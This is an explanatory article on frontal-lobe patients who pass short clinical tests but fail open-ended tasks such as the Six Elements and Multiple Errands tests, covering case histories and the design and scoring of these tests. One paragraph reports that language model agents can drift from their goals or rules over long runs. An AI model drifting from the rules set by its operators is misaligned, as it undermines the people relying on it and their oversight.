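# Frontal patients who pass short tests but fail long open-ended tasks, and how far they resemble language model agents

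## How can someone pass the tests and still be unable to manage a day?

Some people with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, score well on intelligence tests and on clinicians' short tests of planning and self-control, but cannot manage an ordinary day. Many of them can explain what needs doing. When they have to organise several simple jobs by themselves, they break rules, abandon plans, or spend hours on something that should take minutes. Neuropsychologists call this pattern strategy application disorder. The name comes from a 1991 paper by Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, who designed tests to reveal the problem. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) uses a wider label, the "frontal lobe paradox", for patients who can describe a logical course of action but fail to follow it in real life.

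Clinicians had seen such patients long before 1991. Two cases recur in the literature: a woman who could not prepare a supper and an accountant who lost his career.

### A supper and a career

In December 1928 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated in Montreal on his sister, Ruth, who had suffered from seizures since she was a teenager, to remove a tumour in her right frontal lobe. According to *When Canada’s Most Famous Brain Surgeon Almost Killed His Own Sister*, an excerpt in The Walrus from a book by the journalist Eric Andrew-Gee, he took out about an eighth of her brain. She recovered quickly and went home to her family, and in 1930 Penfield reported that she had no frontal symptoms. He supposed that other parts of the brain had taken over the lobe's functions while the tumour slowly grew.

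By 1932 Penfield had changed his mind. *Against the Current* (Leblanc, 2019) quotes an address from that year in which he admitted that his sister had not run the household to her own standard, and attributed this to "a lack of capacity for planned administration". The scene that made her famous is in a 1935 paper by Penfield and his colleague Joseph Evans, and *Cooking breakfast after a brain injury* (Tanguay, Davidson and colleagues, 2014) reprints it. About a year after the operation, she planned a simple supper for one guest and four members of her family. When the time came, all the food was in the kitchen and one or two things were on the stove, but the salad was not ready, she had not started the meat, and she was distressed and confused after a long effort alone. She could not get the parts of the meal ready at the same time, though nothing in the passage suggests that she had forgotten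 how to make a salad.

The supper is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Leblanc points out that the tumour had already crossed into the other frontal lobe, which Penfield left out of his later accounts. It kept growing despite X-ray treatment, a second surgeon operated, and she died about two years after the first operation. The growing tumour may therefore have impaired her cooking as much as the missing lobe did. The published accounts also report no test scores alongside the supper. Testing of Penfield's frontal patients came later, after the psychologist Donald Hebb joined him in 1937. Hebb tested six people with large frontal removals and found that their scores either rose after surgery or stayed in the normal range. He concluded that the operation could have only a small effect on intelligence test performance.

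In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published a case that covers both a patient's test scores and his daily life. The patient, EVR, was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumour pressing on both his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, leaving damage to the underside of the lobes and the lower part of their inner surfaces. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) describes what followed. EVR returned to work after three months, then quit to start a building partnership with a former co-worker whom the firm had fired, and lost his entire savings. Several employers hired and then dismissed him, mostly because he came late and was disorganised. His wife of many years left him, and he remarried and divorced again. He spent some entire days shaving and washing his hair. He would not part with dead houseplants, old phone books or five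 broken television sets. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2018) reports that he could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

Two years after the operation, this same man had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ (measured with puzzles and pictures) of 108 and a memory score of 140. The average on each scale is 100. Newstead and colleagues put his IQ at over 130; examiners tested him more than once, which may explain the difference. His results on a standard personality questionnaire were also normal. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional, had no neurological cause and would respond to psychotherapy.

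EVR could also reason about other people's difficulties. An examiner described a psychiatrist who refuses to treat a patient after learning that the patient had once resorted to cannibalism to survive. EVR answered that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the man's illness and not to judge him. Eslinger and Damasio wrote that EVR could recall normal patterns of social behaviour when asked, but that "real life situations failed to evoke them".

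The accountant and the cook may not have had the same disorder. Penfield's sister, the cook, had a sensible aim but lost control of the order and timing. EVR, the accountant, often chose badly in the first place. Damasio's group came to explain patients like him by a weakened emotional response to reward, which normally steers people away from bad choices. That explanation fits EVR's building partnership better than the cook's supper with no meat.

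A large frontal removal does not always ruin a person's life. Loring and Meador also describe K.M., a young man from whom Penfield removed about a third of the frontal lobes on both sides to stop severe epilepsy. Before the operation he had been violent and forgetful, and would set out to post a letter and not post it. Afterward he found work, managed his money and served in the army until a seizure ended his service. His IQ rose from 83 to 94 after surgery, though a change of test form may account for some of the gain. Hebb and Penfield thought that the scarred, seizing tissue had done more harm than removing it did.

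Newstead and colleagues searched for evidence behind the paradox and found rather little. From more than 20,000 search results they kept 28 documents. Only seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000, and the more recent position articles tended to cite the same old patients or one another. Their search used the names of syndromes, so it would have missed studies that measure the same trouble under another description. The paradox still matters in practice because professionals in Britain who assess whether someone has the mental capacity to make decisions about their own care often rely on an interview, and a patient like EVR does very well in interviews.

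### What the standard tests ask of a person

The frontal lobes are roughly the front third of the brain. A strip at the back of them controls movement, and in most people an area on the left side is needed to produce speech. In cases like these, clinicians are concerned with damage to the prefrontal cortex, which is everything in front of those regions. Anatomists divide it into an outer side (dorsolateral), an inner surface where the two halves of the brain face each other (medial) and an underside above the eyes (orbital).

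This tissue is thought to support executive function, the control processes a person uses to plan, start, monitor and switch behaviour in pursuit of a goal. *Fifty Years of Prefrontal Cortex Research* (Burgess and Stuss, 2017) recommends that test designers distinguish these processes from the frontal region itself, because problems elsewhere in the brain can also disrupt planning.

Four tests do most of the work in clinics.

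In **Wisconsin card sorting**, the person places cards one at a time under four model cards that differ in colour, shape and number. The examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect", without revealing the sorting rule. After ten correct cards in a row, the rule changes without warning. The test ends after six completed rules or 128 cards.

In a **verbal fluency** test, a person lists as many words as possible beginning with a given letter in a fixed time. In one written version, they have five minutes to write words beginning with S.

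**Trail Making** is a timed pencil-and-paper test. The person first draws a line joining scattered numbers in order, then alternates between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B and so on).

In the **Stroop** test, the person sees colour words printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and must name the ink colour. Most adults read so automatically that they have to stop themselves from saying the word.

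These tests do detect some frontal damage. In the 1960s, the psychologist Brenda Milner gave card sorting to Penfield's patients. *Brenda Milner* (Kolb, 2022) reports that patients who lost tissue on the outer side of the frontal lobes completed an average of 3.3 rules before surgery and 1.4 after it. Kolb later tested a professor of botany who had a damaged left frontal lobe and a very high verbal IQ. The professor wrote down a handful of words, sat silent for some minutes and said he could not think of any more.

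EVR completed all six rules in 70 cards, close to the minimum of 60 (six runs of ten). His injury was to the underside and lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. Milner's group with damage to the underside and the temporal lobe also did well after surgery, at 4.9 rules. A good card-sorting score therefore gives some information about the outer side of the frontal lobes and much less about the rest, which is one reason a frontal patient may pass.

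The form of the tests is another reason. In all four, the examiner sets a single goal, starts the trial and decides when it is over, usually within minutes. Even in card sorting, where the rule is hidden, the aim is clear and the examiner says whether each card is right. Penfield's sister had nobody to tell her when to put the meat on. Newstead and colleagues suggest that patients may do well in the office because the tasks there have clear rules and requirements, which much of daily life lacks.

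There are good reasons for building tests this way. Tanguay and colleagues, who call the standard measures "brief, non-natural tasks", note that examiners can give and score them identically everywhere, use them to try to isolate one process at a time, and compare the results with brain imaging and animal research. But the tests were not originally meant to predict how a patient would cope at home. Paul Burgess and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that most of the tests in common use were not designed to assess patients at all. Card sorting came from David Grant at the University of Wisconsin, who wanted a human version of a task in which monkeys learn a rule and must then drop it. J. Ridley Stroop tested his colour words on college students in the 1930s. Trail Making was part of a US Army test battery, and written word fluency came from Louis Thurstone's research on the structure of normal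 intelligence. Clinicians borrowed all four, found them useful, and kept them. In 2017 Burgess and Stuss still described practising neuropsychologists as "desperately in need" of new measures.

### Separate abilities, or a harder test?

When one ability is impaired and another is spared, neuropsychologists call it a dissociation and take it as evidence that the two abilities are separate. EVR's test scores and daily life look like a clear case, but a well-known problem with this inference is that damage to a single ability can produce the same pattern. If card sorting and running a household draw on the same ability, and running a household needs more of it, a mild injury would leave a patient with enough to sort the cards but too little to run the household.

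The usual remedy is to look for patients with the opposite pattern. Milner's results contain a tidy example. She gave patients a word fluency test and a test of verbal recall:

| Site of removal | Mean IQ | Word fluency | Verbal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left frontal lobe | 115.3 | 35.4 | 18.9 |
| Left temporal lobe | 115.3 | 57.6 | 12.4 |

The frontal patients did badly on fluency but had normal recall, while the temporal patients did badly on recall but not on fluency. This pattern, called a double dissociation, cannot arise just because one test is a harder measure of the same ability. If fluency were the harder test, the temporal patients should have done badly on it too. If recall were harder, the frontal patients should have done badly on recall as well. A double dissociation is therefore much stronger evidence of separate abilities than a single patient who passes one test and fails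 another.

Some people show something like the reverse pattern. Tanguay and colleagues cite studies in which people with low card-sorting scores did not behave badly in everyday life, as well as studies of people with good scores and severe everyday trouble. This counts against the idea that a day is merely a harder card test, but it is not conclusive, because some people's days are easier than others'. Someone with low scores may follow a steady routine, or live with a spouse who does the planning, and so never face the demand that Penfield's sister could not meet. A fair comparison needs to give everybody the same open-ended task, one that healthy people can manage and that leaves each person to decide what to do and when.

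Language model agents present a similar puzzle. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with tools: it takes an action, such as running code or opening a file, reads the result, and chooses the next action, until it stops or someone stops it. Many evaluations of language models, like the clinic's tests, are short and have a goal set by someone else. Researchers have reported agents that do well on short evaluations but drift from their goal or their rules over a long run. This resembles the pattern in frontal patients, but in both cases it is unclear whether long tasks require some ability that short tests don't measure, or are more of the same work with more chances to slip.

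## What do the Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests ask people to do?

Shallice and Burgess wanted tasks that were as loosely organised as a day at home but that an examiner could still score, so they devised a desk test and a shopping trip. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) describes both as sets of "fairly simple but open-ended tasks" lasting 15 to 30 minutes. Almost anyone could do any one of the jobs, but the tests are difficult because there are several jobs, there is little time, and nobody tells the person when to move from one to the next.

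Psychologists call this multitasking. *The impact of secondary tasks on multitasking in a virtual environment* (Law, Logie and Pearson, 2006) uses the word for a situation in which someone has several tasks, cannot do them at the same time, and has too little time to do them one after another, so they have to put each task down and pick it up again later. Cooking is one of the paper's everyday examples, and the supper that Penfield's sister could not manage fits the definition well.

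### The Six Elements Test

In the Six Elements test, a person has 15 minutes to work on three kinds of task: solving arithmetic problems, writing down the names of pictures, and dictation (talking into a recorder about a simple topic). Each kind has two parts, making six elements in all.

People may do the parts in any order, except that they may not do the two parts of the same kind back to back. After the first set of sums, for example, a person must turn to the pictures or the dictation before starting the second set.

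People score more by spreading their time across the parts, because early items in each part earn more points than later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the first ten items in any part earn three points each, the next ten earn two, and all later items earn one. Someone who completes four items a minute without mistakes will finish 60 in the 15-minute test. They score 180 if they do ten items in each of the six parts, 120 if they do 30 items in each of two parts, and 90 if they spend the whole test on one part.

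The best strategy is therefore to do a little of each task and move on while the current one is still going well. People must switch at least five times without any cue. The sums, for example, do not run out or become impossible after two and a half minutes.

Tranel and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, followed the 1991 procedure closely. They gave people five rules, told them to maximise their scores, then watched from outside the room through a one-way window. Their 20 healthy volunteers attempted 4.9 of the six tasks on average. Missing one task is therefore fairly ordinary, and an examiner needs to know how healthy people perform before drawing strong conclusions from a patient's score.

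Most clinics use a simpler form, the Modified Six Elements Test, which Barbara Wilson, Burgess and others included in a 1996 set of tests called the Behavioural Assessment of the Dysexecutive Syndrome, or BADS. ("Dysexecutive" is a clinical word for poor executive function.) According to *Assessing Cognitive Estimation and Its Effects on Community Integration*, the three kinds of task and the rule on order are the same, but the time limit is shorter, at ten minutes, and the examiner explicitly tells people to work on at least part of all six tasks.

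The scoring is also simpler. In the French adaptation described in *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke*, the score depends on how many tasks a person attempts while keeping to the rules, so five sums count as much as fifty. This makes the test quicker to mark, but it also removes some of the thinking, because people already know that they should try every part. In the original, they could work this out from the points.

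*Assessment of Executive Function for Schizophrenia in Hong Kong* (Chan and Chen, 2005) used the same three kinds of task, and *Characterizing executive dysfunctions in patients with schizo-obsessive comorbidity* (2026) used a Chinese version. In the Six Parts Test, a five-minute version for children, participants count pictures, name pictures, and sort beads or nuts and bolts. According to *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking*, the examiner stresses to the children that they will not have time to finish.

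### The Multiple Errands Test

For the Multiple Errands test, Shallice and Burgess sent people to Lamb's Conduit Street, a London shopping street near the National Hospital, with a list of errands. Tranel and colleagues ran their version in an Iowa City shopping mall. It had 11 tasks: buying six items, finding four pieces of information, and checking in once with the examiner. Instead of the check-in, the London version required people to be at a certain place at a set time.

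Most of the errands are trivial, such as buying a brown loaf or a packet of fruit pastilles. A few take some thought, such as finding out which place in Britain was coldest the day before. In 1991 that meant getting a newspaper or asking someone who had read one.

The rules make the errands harder. Logie, Law and colleagues report that two of the rules in the original test were to spend as little money as possible and to enter no shop more than once. The second rule makes it risky to work down the list in order. If the first and ninth errands both need the newsagent, the person has to notice this before leaving the newsagent the first time. Law and colleagues add that too much backtracking uses up the time, so a sensible route matters as much as any single purchase.

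Some of the errands also contain a hidden problem. In 2006 Burgess and colleagues gave the example of a postcard that people must write and send, although nobody has given them a pen and the list doesn't mention one. They may use only things they bought in the street, so they can't borrow a pen, and they are supposed to spend as little as possible. The obvious solution is to buy the cheapest pen available. But someone who notices the problem only after leaving the stationer's cannot go back in and has to find another shop that sells pens.

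An examiner follows the person and writes down what happens. Shallice and Burgess sorted the mistakes into four types, and most later versions of the test use the same names for these types. The examples below are simple illustrations.

| Type of error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficiency | A better way of doing the task was available | Making two trips to the post office when one would have done |
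| Rule break | The person violates a stated rule | Going back into the baker's for a second time |
| Interpretation failure | The person misunderstands what a task requires | Looking up today's coldest place, believing that to be the question |
| Task failure | The person does not do a task, or does not do it satisfactorily | Coming back without the loaf |

Tranel and colleagues added the four types of error into one total, which counts a needless detour the same as a missed appointment. Their healthy volunteers made 3.4 errors on average, so a perfect trip is unusual. They also counted the tasks people attempted, the tasks they completed, and the tasks they completed without an error. A person who rushes through every errand while ignoring the rules will score well on the first two counts and badly on the third.

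Different versions of the errands test can classify the same error differently. *Available Virtual Reality-Based Tools for Executive Functions* describes a version set in a computer-generated town, where buying pens for four dollars instead of two counts as a task failure. On the London street, the same purchase would break the rule about spending. The virtual version also defines wandering as at least 30 seconds of walking around without carrying out a task, while many examiners would have to judge it by eye. The number of rule breaks may therefore not be comparable between versions.

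### The Hotel Test and its score

In 2002, Tom Manly and colleagues published the Hotel Test, a Six Elements Test with a more believable setting. Caletti, Paoli and colleagues (2013) describe the full version in *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients*. The person has 15 minutes to spend some time on each of five hotel jobs, including making up guests' bills, sorting coins and proofreading a brochure. At two set times, they must also press a button to open or close the hotel's garage. The examiner records how many jobs the person tries, whether they operate the garage on time, and how far they stray from dividing their time evenly between the jobs.

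Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, shortened this test to three jobs in nine minutes and left out the garage. They asked people to imagine a job interview at a hotel. In one set of materials, the jobs were putting conference name tags in alphabetical order, sorting invoices by vendor and sorting bills by customer. The examiner explained that nobody could finish any of the jobs in the time, and that the aim was to do some of each job and spend as long as possible on each. A clock on the table faced away from the person, who could turn it round to look at any time but then had to turn it back.

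Nine minutes is 540 seconds, so the ideal is 180 seconds on each job. To get the score, the examiner takes the difference between the actual time and 180 seconds for each job, ignores whether it is over or under, and adds up the three differences:

score = |t₁ − 180| + |t₂ − 180| + |t₃ − 180|

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the seconds spent on the three jobs. Zero is perfect and higher scores are worse.

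| Seconds on each job | Differences from 180 | Score | Jobs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 / 180 / 180 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 300 / 200 / 40 | 120 + 20 + 140 | 280 | 3 |
| 270 / 270 / 0 | 90 + 90 + 180 | 360 | 2 |
| 500 / 20 / 20 | 320 + 160 + 160 | 640 | 3 |
| 540 / 0 / 0 | 360 + 180 + 180 | 720 | 1 |

If the person works for the whole nine minutes, every misplaced second counts twice, once for the job that got too much time and once for the job that got too little. The person who scored 280 in the second row therefore misplaced 140 seconds. The worst possible score is 720. Scores from the version with five jobs and 15 minutes are not interchangeable with these, because the ideal is still 180 seconds per job but someone who never leaves the first job scores 720 + 4 × 180 = 1,440.

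The third and fourth rows show why it helps to record more than one measure. The person who splits the time between two jobs and forgets the third gets a much better time score than the person who spends 500 seconds on one job and then briefly tries the others. If the examiner only counts jobs tried, the second person scores higher. Neither measure shows whether the invoices ended up in the right piles.

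Smith and colleagues gave everyone the test twice, with different jobs and two kinds of planned interruption. People, especially the healthy ones, had a better strategy the second time, so the main analysis used only the first attempt. This makes recovery harder to measure by repeating the test, because part of the difficulty is gone once a person has seen how the time runs out.

### Hospitals, department stores and screens

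The errands test depends on a particular street, so researchers elsewhere have had to rewrite it. A version for hospitals appeared in 2002. The version Caletti and colleagues used in Milan had 12 subtasks. People had to collect an envelope from a secretary, buy a bottle of water, use the internal phone and post something to an outside address. They also had to find out how many parking spaces the hospital had for visitors and when its bar opened and closed on Fridays and Saturdays. About 20 minutes after starting, they had to phone the examiner and say what time it was.

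A hospital version is easier to run with inpatients and avoids a trip into town, but examiners still have to rewrite it for each building. Antoniak, Clores and colleagues (2019), in *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, point out that this takes time, that it is hard to make the new errands as complex as the old ones, and that results from different sites are then difficult to compare.

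One version of the Multiple Errands test uses a single set of errands for any large department store. Its developers visited stores from several international chains, drafted 12 tasks and nine rules, and sent them to seven experts. Four replied, and all four accepted the nine rules and eight of the tasks. Few department stores have a postal counter, so people return an item to customer service instead of posting a letter, and buy a toothbrush instead of a stamp. The store has to sell cards and magazines, accept immediate returns, and have at least two services with their own opening hours, such as a pharmacy and a photo centre. As a small distraction, borrowed from an earlier version, the person must also pick up a store flyer along the way and hand it over at the end.

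People carry a clipboard with the tasks and rules, a ten-dollar bill, and a phone, and must meet the examiner ten minutes after they start. If they ask a question during the test, the examiner answers either "I'll leave that up to you" or "Do your best."

This version supplies a clipboard with a pen attached, so participants don't have to find a pen. The scoring is also narrower. Antoniak and colleagues count inefficiencies and misunderstandings together as partial task failures, and make notes on many other odd behaviours optional because raters find them hard to score consistently. Their version is easier to repeat across cities, but it may miss some of the unusual mistakes that people make on a street of small shops. A separate version for use at home also works across sites without rewriting. Monash Health's *Validity of the MET* (2024) lists further versions for young people and for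 people with intellectual disabilities.

Researchers wanted computer versions because, according to Law and colleagues, real shopping trips take a long time, unforeseen things happen in shops, and some patients have become distressed or behaved inappropriately in public. In 2001 McGeorge and colleagues built a virtual copy of a university building and gave people office errands in both the real building and the copy. They found no difference in results between the two, but with only five patients and five healthy people, the study could easily have missed one.

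McGeorge's test gave people 12 errands, 20 minutes and a list they could look at throughout. Law and colleagues found that undergraduates did almost perfectly on it, so they changed it to seven errands in eight minutes and made people memorise the list. This solved the problem of perfect scores but also tested memory, which the London street test did not. A later related test, the Edinburgh Virtual Errands Test, has eight errands in eight minutes in a four-storey building. *The relationship between internet-gaming experience and executive functions* describes some of them, such as taking a brown package from one room to another, meeting a person before three minutes have passed and turning on a cinema at five and a half minutes. People may do the errands in any order but may not enter rooms that are not on the list.

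Other groups set the test in a virtual supermarket. In *Virtual multiple errands test (VMET)*, people practise in a smaller shop, then steer through the aisles with a joystick and press a button to pick products off the shelves. *A Computational Approach for the Assessment of Executive Functions* reports that they receive a map, a wristwatch, a pen and a sheet of rules along with the shopping list. *Performance in complex life situations* compared a real shopping centre with a virtual one. The real version required people to meet the examiner at a set place and time. This was impossible in the virtual version, so people instead had to tell the examiner at a set time how many products they had bought. That still tests whether they remember to act at the right moment, but they no longer have to plan a route to a meeting place.

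The simplest version is a tablet test from Oxford. Webb, Jespersen and colleagues present it in *The Oxford digital multiple errands test (OxMET)* as a quicker, simplified alternative, and they tried it on 124 healthy people and 105 stroke survivors. It can be used at a bedside and gives every patient the same shops, but there are no shop assistants to deal with or crowds to walk through. Antoniak and colleagues caution that people do not perform in a virtual world exactly as they do in a real one, although newer headsets have narrowed the gap, at least for navigation.

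### What the examiner leaves to the person

These tests all consist of easy tasks, so a person who fails probably doesn't fail because they can't do arithmetic or buy bread. The person also chooses the order of the tasks, within the rules.

More unusually, people get no signal that it is time to switch, whereas laboratory switching tasks normally include a cue. Smith and colleagues used a cued task alongside the Hotel Test. People judged either a picture or a word, depending on which corners of a blue square were rounded, and the rounded corners moved to the other side after four, six or twelve trials. In the Hotel Test, nothing on the table changes when three minutes are up. The next invoice looks like the last one, and the clock faces away from the person taking the test.

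The tests also give people little feedback. In card sorting, the examiner soon lets people know when they have lost track. On an errand, the examiner walks behind taking notes and does not comment when someone goes into the same shop twice. The virtual building gives some feedback, because a message appears at the top of the screen whenever a person completes an errand, but it does not warn them about errands they have left out.

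Finally, the rules apply throughout the test but only matter now and then. A person might follow the rule against revisiting shops for 20 minutes without effort, then need it when they remember the pen and see the door of the stationer's they have already visited. In many versions they carry the rules on a sheet of paper, which they can reread whenever they think to.

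## What did the first patients do?

Shallice and Burgess studied three people with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. According to *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, the patients scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence but had severe difficulty with both the new desk test and the new shopping test.

Two of the three also did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function. The third did not, but later accounts sometimes omit this exception. For example, Caletti and colleagues write in *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning* that all three performed well on a wide range of conventional executive tests.

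One of the three patients in the 1991 study did poorly on both short and long frontal tests, despite preserved intelligence scores. The same impairment could account for both failures, so only the other two patients show the paradox of passing short tests but failing long ones.

### Staying too long

The patients typically spent too long on individual tasks. This is a serious problem in the Six Elements test, because someone who spends six minutes on the first set of sums and five on the picture names has only four minutes left for the other four parts. Their sums may be correct, so an examiner who looked only at the answers would see little wrong.

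At least most of the time, these patients stayed on a task too long. If they had simply been distractible, we would expect them to have left the sums early, started on the pictures, and soon left those too.

It looks more like perseveration, the clinical term for continuing a response after it has stopped being appropriate. In card sorting, a patient who perseverates keeps sorting by colour after the examiner has begun to say "incorrect". But that patient is ignoring a signal that the Six Elements test doesn't provide. A patient could respond well to "incorrect" and still never think of moving on when nobody says anything. Shallice and Burgess gave a similar explanation, proposing that the patients could not recall an earlier intention after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it.

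All three patients failed the desk test as well as the shopping trip, which helps with the older question of why some frontal patients seem unimpaired in the consulting room but are plainly impaired outside it. The neurologist Marsel Mesulam described such patients in 1986, and Volle, Gonen-Yaacovi and colleagues (2011), in *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory*, trace the use of the word "mystery" for them to him. Mesulam suspected that the office itself might supply "sufficient external structure" to curb some of the bad behaviour.

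The Six Elements test was not easy for these three patients, even though they took it at a desk with a professional nearby and no traffic, shopkeepers or crowds. A quiet, supervised room was therefore not enough for them to perform normally. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2009) later addressed Mesulam's question directly with a series of cases and a review. They concluded that traditional assessments miss some functions of the prefrontal cortex, and that better tests could in principle still be given in an office. On this view, the room matters less than what the examiner asks the patient to do.

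### Had they forgotten the rules, or not bothered?

A patient may score badly on these tests simply because they forgot the instructions or didn't care enough to follow them. Shallice and Burgess concluded that they could rule out both memory and motivational problems. Ruling out memory problems is the safer conclusion, if "memory" is defined carefully.

A person doing errands has to remember the rules, which errands they have already done, and, at the right moment, that they have something to do. Psychologists call the last of these prospective memory, or memory for delayed intentions. It can fail on its own. Most people have walked past a postbox with a letter in their pocket, even though they could have said, if asked, that they meant to post it.

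Shallice and Burgess explain the patients' behaviour as one kind of memory failure, so they cannot have meant to exclude every memory problem. They excluded the ordinary kind, in which the person no longer has the information. The distinction matters to anyone who reads that the patients' memory was fine. Asking a patient to repeat the rules is therefore a poor check on whether the patient will act on them.

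*The effects of focal and diffuse brain damage on strategy application* (1998) describes a study with larger samples. The researchers gave a new test, designed to have fewer of the usual constraints, to people with frontal lesions, people with traumatic brain injury and healthy older people. Inefficient strategies varied systematically across the three groups, and forgetting the test instructions did not explain them. Group results cannot show why a particular patient failed in 1991, but they make forgotten instructions a less likely cause.

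Lack of motivation is harder to rule out. The patients' good scores on intelligence tests show that they made an effort when an examiner sat opposite them and asked one question after another. But they failed when left to run things themselves, and the scores aren't evidence that they tried as hard then. They may have lacked drive only when nobody was prompting them.

The way the patients failed is some evidence against indifference. A person who didn't care about the test might be expected to stop early or do very little, but patients who stayed too long at their sums were still working. This evidence isn't decisive, because continuing the same task may be easiest for someone who can't summon the effort to stop and reconsider. Paying patients by the point would test indifference more directly. If the money didn't change how they divided their time, indifference would be an unlikely cause.

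Emotion also seems to matter in other frontal patients. *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, by Tranel and colleagues, who work in the Iowa tradition that began with EVR, covers patients with damage to the underside and lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. It attributes a substantial part of their everyday trouble to emotional disturbance. Some of these patients react too strongly, and some feel too little. It is uncertain whether the three people from 1991 had damage in that region. So even if their motivation was sound, another patient with the same test results may not have sound motivation.

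### A definition and two more cases

The usual definition comes from *Strategy application disorder* (Burgess, 2000), which uses the term for people who are disorganised and absentminded in daily life, and who plan and decide badly, but score normally on traditional tests. The paper adds that this pattern usually accompanies frontal lobe dysfunction and is most likely to show in situations that require multitasking.

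This definition is based on behaviour. People with the disorder usually have frontal damage, but the definition doesn't require it, nor does it require a bad score on the Six Elements or Multiple Errands test. EVR clearly qualifies because he scored well on tests but lost his jobs. Penfield's sister is a doubtful case because she has no published test scores.

Read strictly, the definition also excludes one of the three patients it was based on, because that patient did badly on other frontal tests. A clinician could reasonably say that this patient had the same trouble with open-ended tasks, plus other deficits. But then normal test scores are not essential to the disorder and only make it easier to see. Someone with poor card sorting and a chaotic life might have the same disorder, with other deficits making it harder to identify.

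Burgess remarked that good cases are rare in the literature, although those that exist show a characteristic pattern. *Unilateral frontal lobectomy can produce strategy application disorder* (Goldstein, Bernard and colleagues, 1993) describes one such patient, a right-handed man of 51. Surgeons had removed a piece five centimetres long from his left frontal lobe to treat a tumour of the brain's supporting cells. He performed normally on standard tests, even though Milner's patients lost much of their word fluency after operations on the same side. His everyday behaviour was markedly different from what these scores would suggest, and he did badly on a test of strategy application.

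The case adds to the 1991 study because the damage came from an operation at a known site and on one side only. So a person does not need damage to both frontal lobes to show the pattern. K.M., who coped well after a large removal on both sides, shows that the amount of missing tissue is a poor guide to how well a patient will cope. The two studies are not fully independent, because Burgess also co-authored Goldstein's paper. Tumours of this type also tend to grow into the surrounding brain, so the damage may have extended beyond the tissue the surgeon removed.

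The other case is an architect with damage to his right prefrontal cortex. Researchers asked him to design a new layout for their laboratory, and gave the same job to a second architect of similar age and education. The patient understood what they wanted and remarked that it was a very simple problem. He still had his professional knowledge, and used it skilfully while working out what the problem involved.

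He then could not move from defining the problem to solving it. He began a preliminary design only after two thirds of the session had passed. Like the head-injured patients, he spent too long on one part of the work and too little on the rest.

Yet he had only one task, with no separate errands to switch between and no rule against visiting the same shop twice. If he had the same impairment as the errand patients, multitasking is a good way to reveal it, but trouble with multitasking can't fully explain it. His task did resemble the errands in that he had no external cue that the first stage was finished. He may also have had a different problem, with turning a general idea into a particular drawing, and the two kinds of patient may look alike only when their performance is timed.

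### What a handful of cases can support

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* has 1,747 citations in Scopus, a database of academic papers, but it is based on only three patients, whose injuries were not the most useful kind to study.

In a road accident the head stops suddenly and the brain keeps moving. The brain can bruise against the skull, often at the front, and the movement can also stretch and tear nerve fibres far from the bruise. A scan may show the bruise clearly but miss much of the tearing. Damage elsewhere, or broken connections between regions that look healthy, may therefore cause some of the symptoms in a patient with an obvious frontal injury.

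In much of the research, many of the "frontal" patients have severe head injuries, and Tranel and colleagues call locating the damage in such people "somewhat hazardous". They add that Shallice and Burgess described their three patients' injuries only briefly. A 2006 review printed a single brain-scan slice for each of two of these patients, but the slices do not show whether the injuries reached the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes.

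To avoid the problem, the Iowa group repeated the tests with people whose damage was stable and well mapped, mostly from strokes or the removal of benign tumours. Nine had damage to the underside and lower inner surface of both frontal lobes. As a group, they scored in the normal range on the standard tests.

| Average per person | Nine frontal patients | 20 healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Six Elements: tasks attempted, out of six | 3.7 | 4.9 |
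| Multiple Errands: total errors | 7.6 | 3.4 |

The shopping trip confirmed the 1991 result. The patients made more than twice as many errors as the healthy volunteers, a gap too large to put down to chance. They also attempted fewer tasks on the desk test, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small, so that test did not confirm the result.

The disagreement has several possible explanations. Nine patients may be too few to reveal a moderate effect. The Six Elements test may depend on a part of the frontal lobes that was intact in most of these nine. Or the severe failures of 1991 may partly reflect the widespread damage that comes with head injury. Tranel and colleagues suggest that patients with head injuries or malignant tumours might show larger effects. The result does show that not everyone with a damaged frontal lobe and normal scores on short tests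 will do as badly on the Six Elements test as the first three patients did.

Another problem is how researchers select patients for case studies. They write up patients with good scores and chaotic lives because the combination is puzzling. Patients with chaotic lives and bad scores attract no special attention, and those who do well on tests and in daily life have no reason to see a neuropsychologist again. Cases chosen this way are bound to show a gap between test scores and daily life, whatever its cause.

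Some gaps of this kind will appear even without a special disorder, because no two tests agree perfectly. Correlation measures this agreement, from 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated to 1 when they match exactly. In their brain-damaged patients, the reliable correlations Tranel and colleagues found between standard executive tests and the new tests were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

If a hospital gave card sorting and the errands test to 1,000 patients, the two sets of scores might each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. In that case, about six of the 50 patients who did worst on the errands would be better than the average patient at card sorting, which is twice as many patients as Shallice and Burgess described.

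Some of the six might have a separate impairment that card sorting does not detect. Others might have slept badly before the shopping trip or been lucky with the cards. A case report on any one of them would look much the same whatever the cause. The 1991 patients are harder to explain away, because they severely failed two quite different tests and passed a range of others. But the example shows why a few striking cases cannot establish that a distinct disorder exists, let alone show how common it is.

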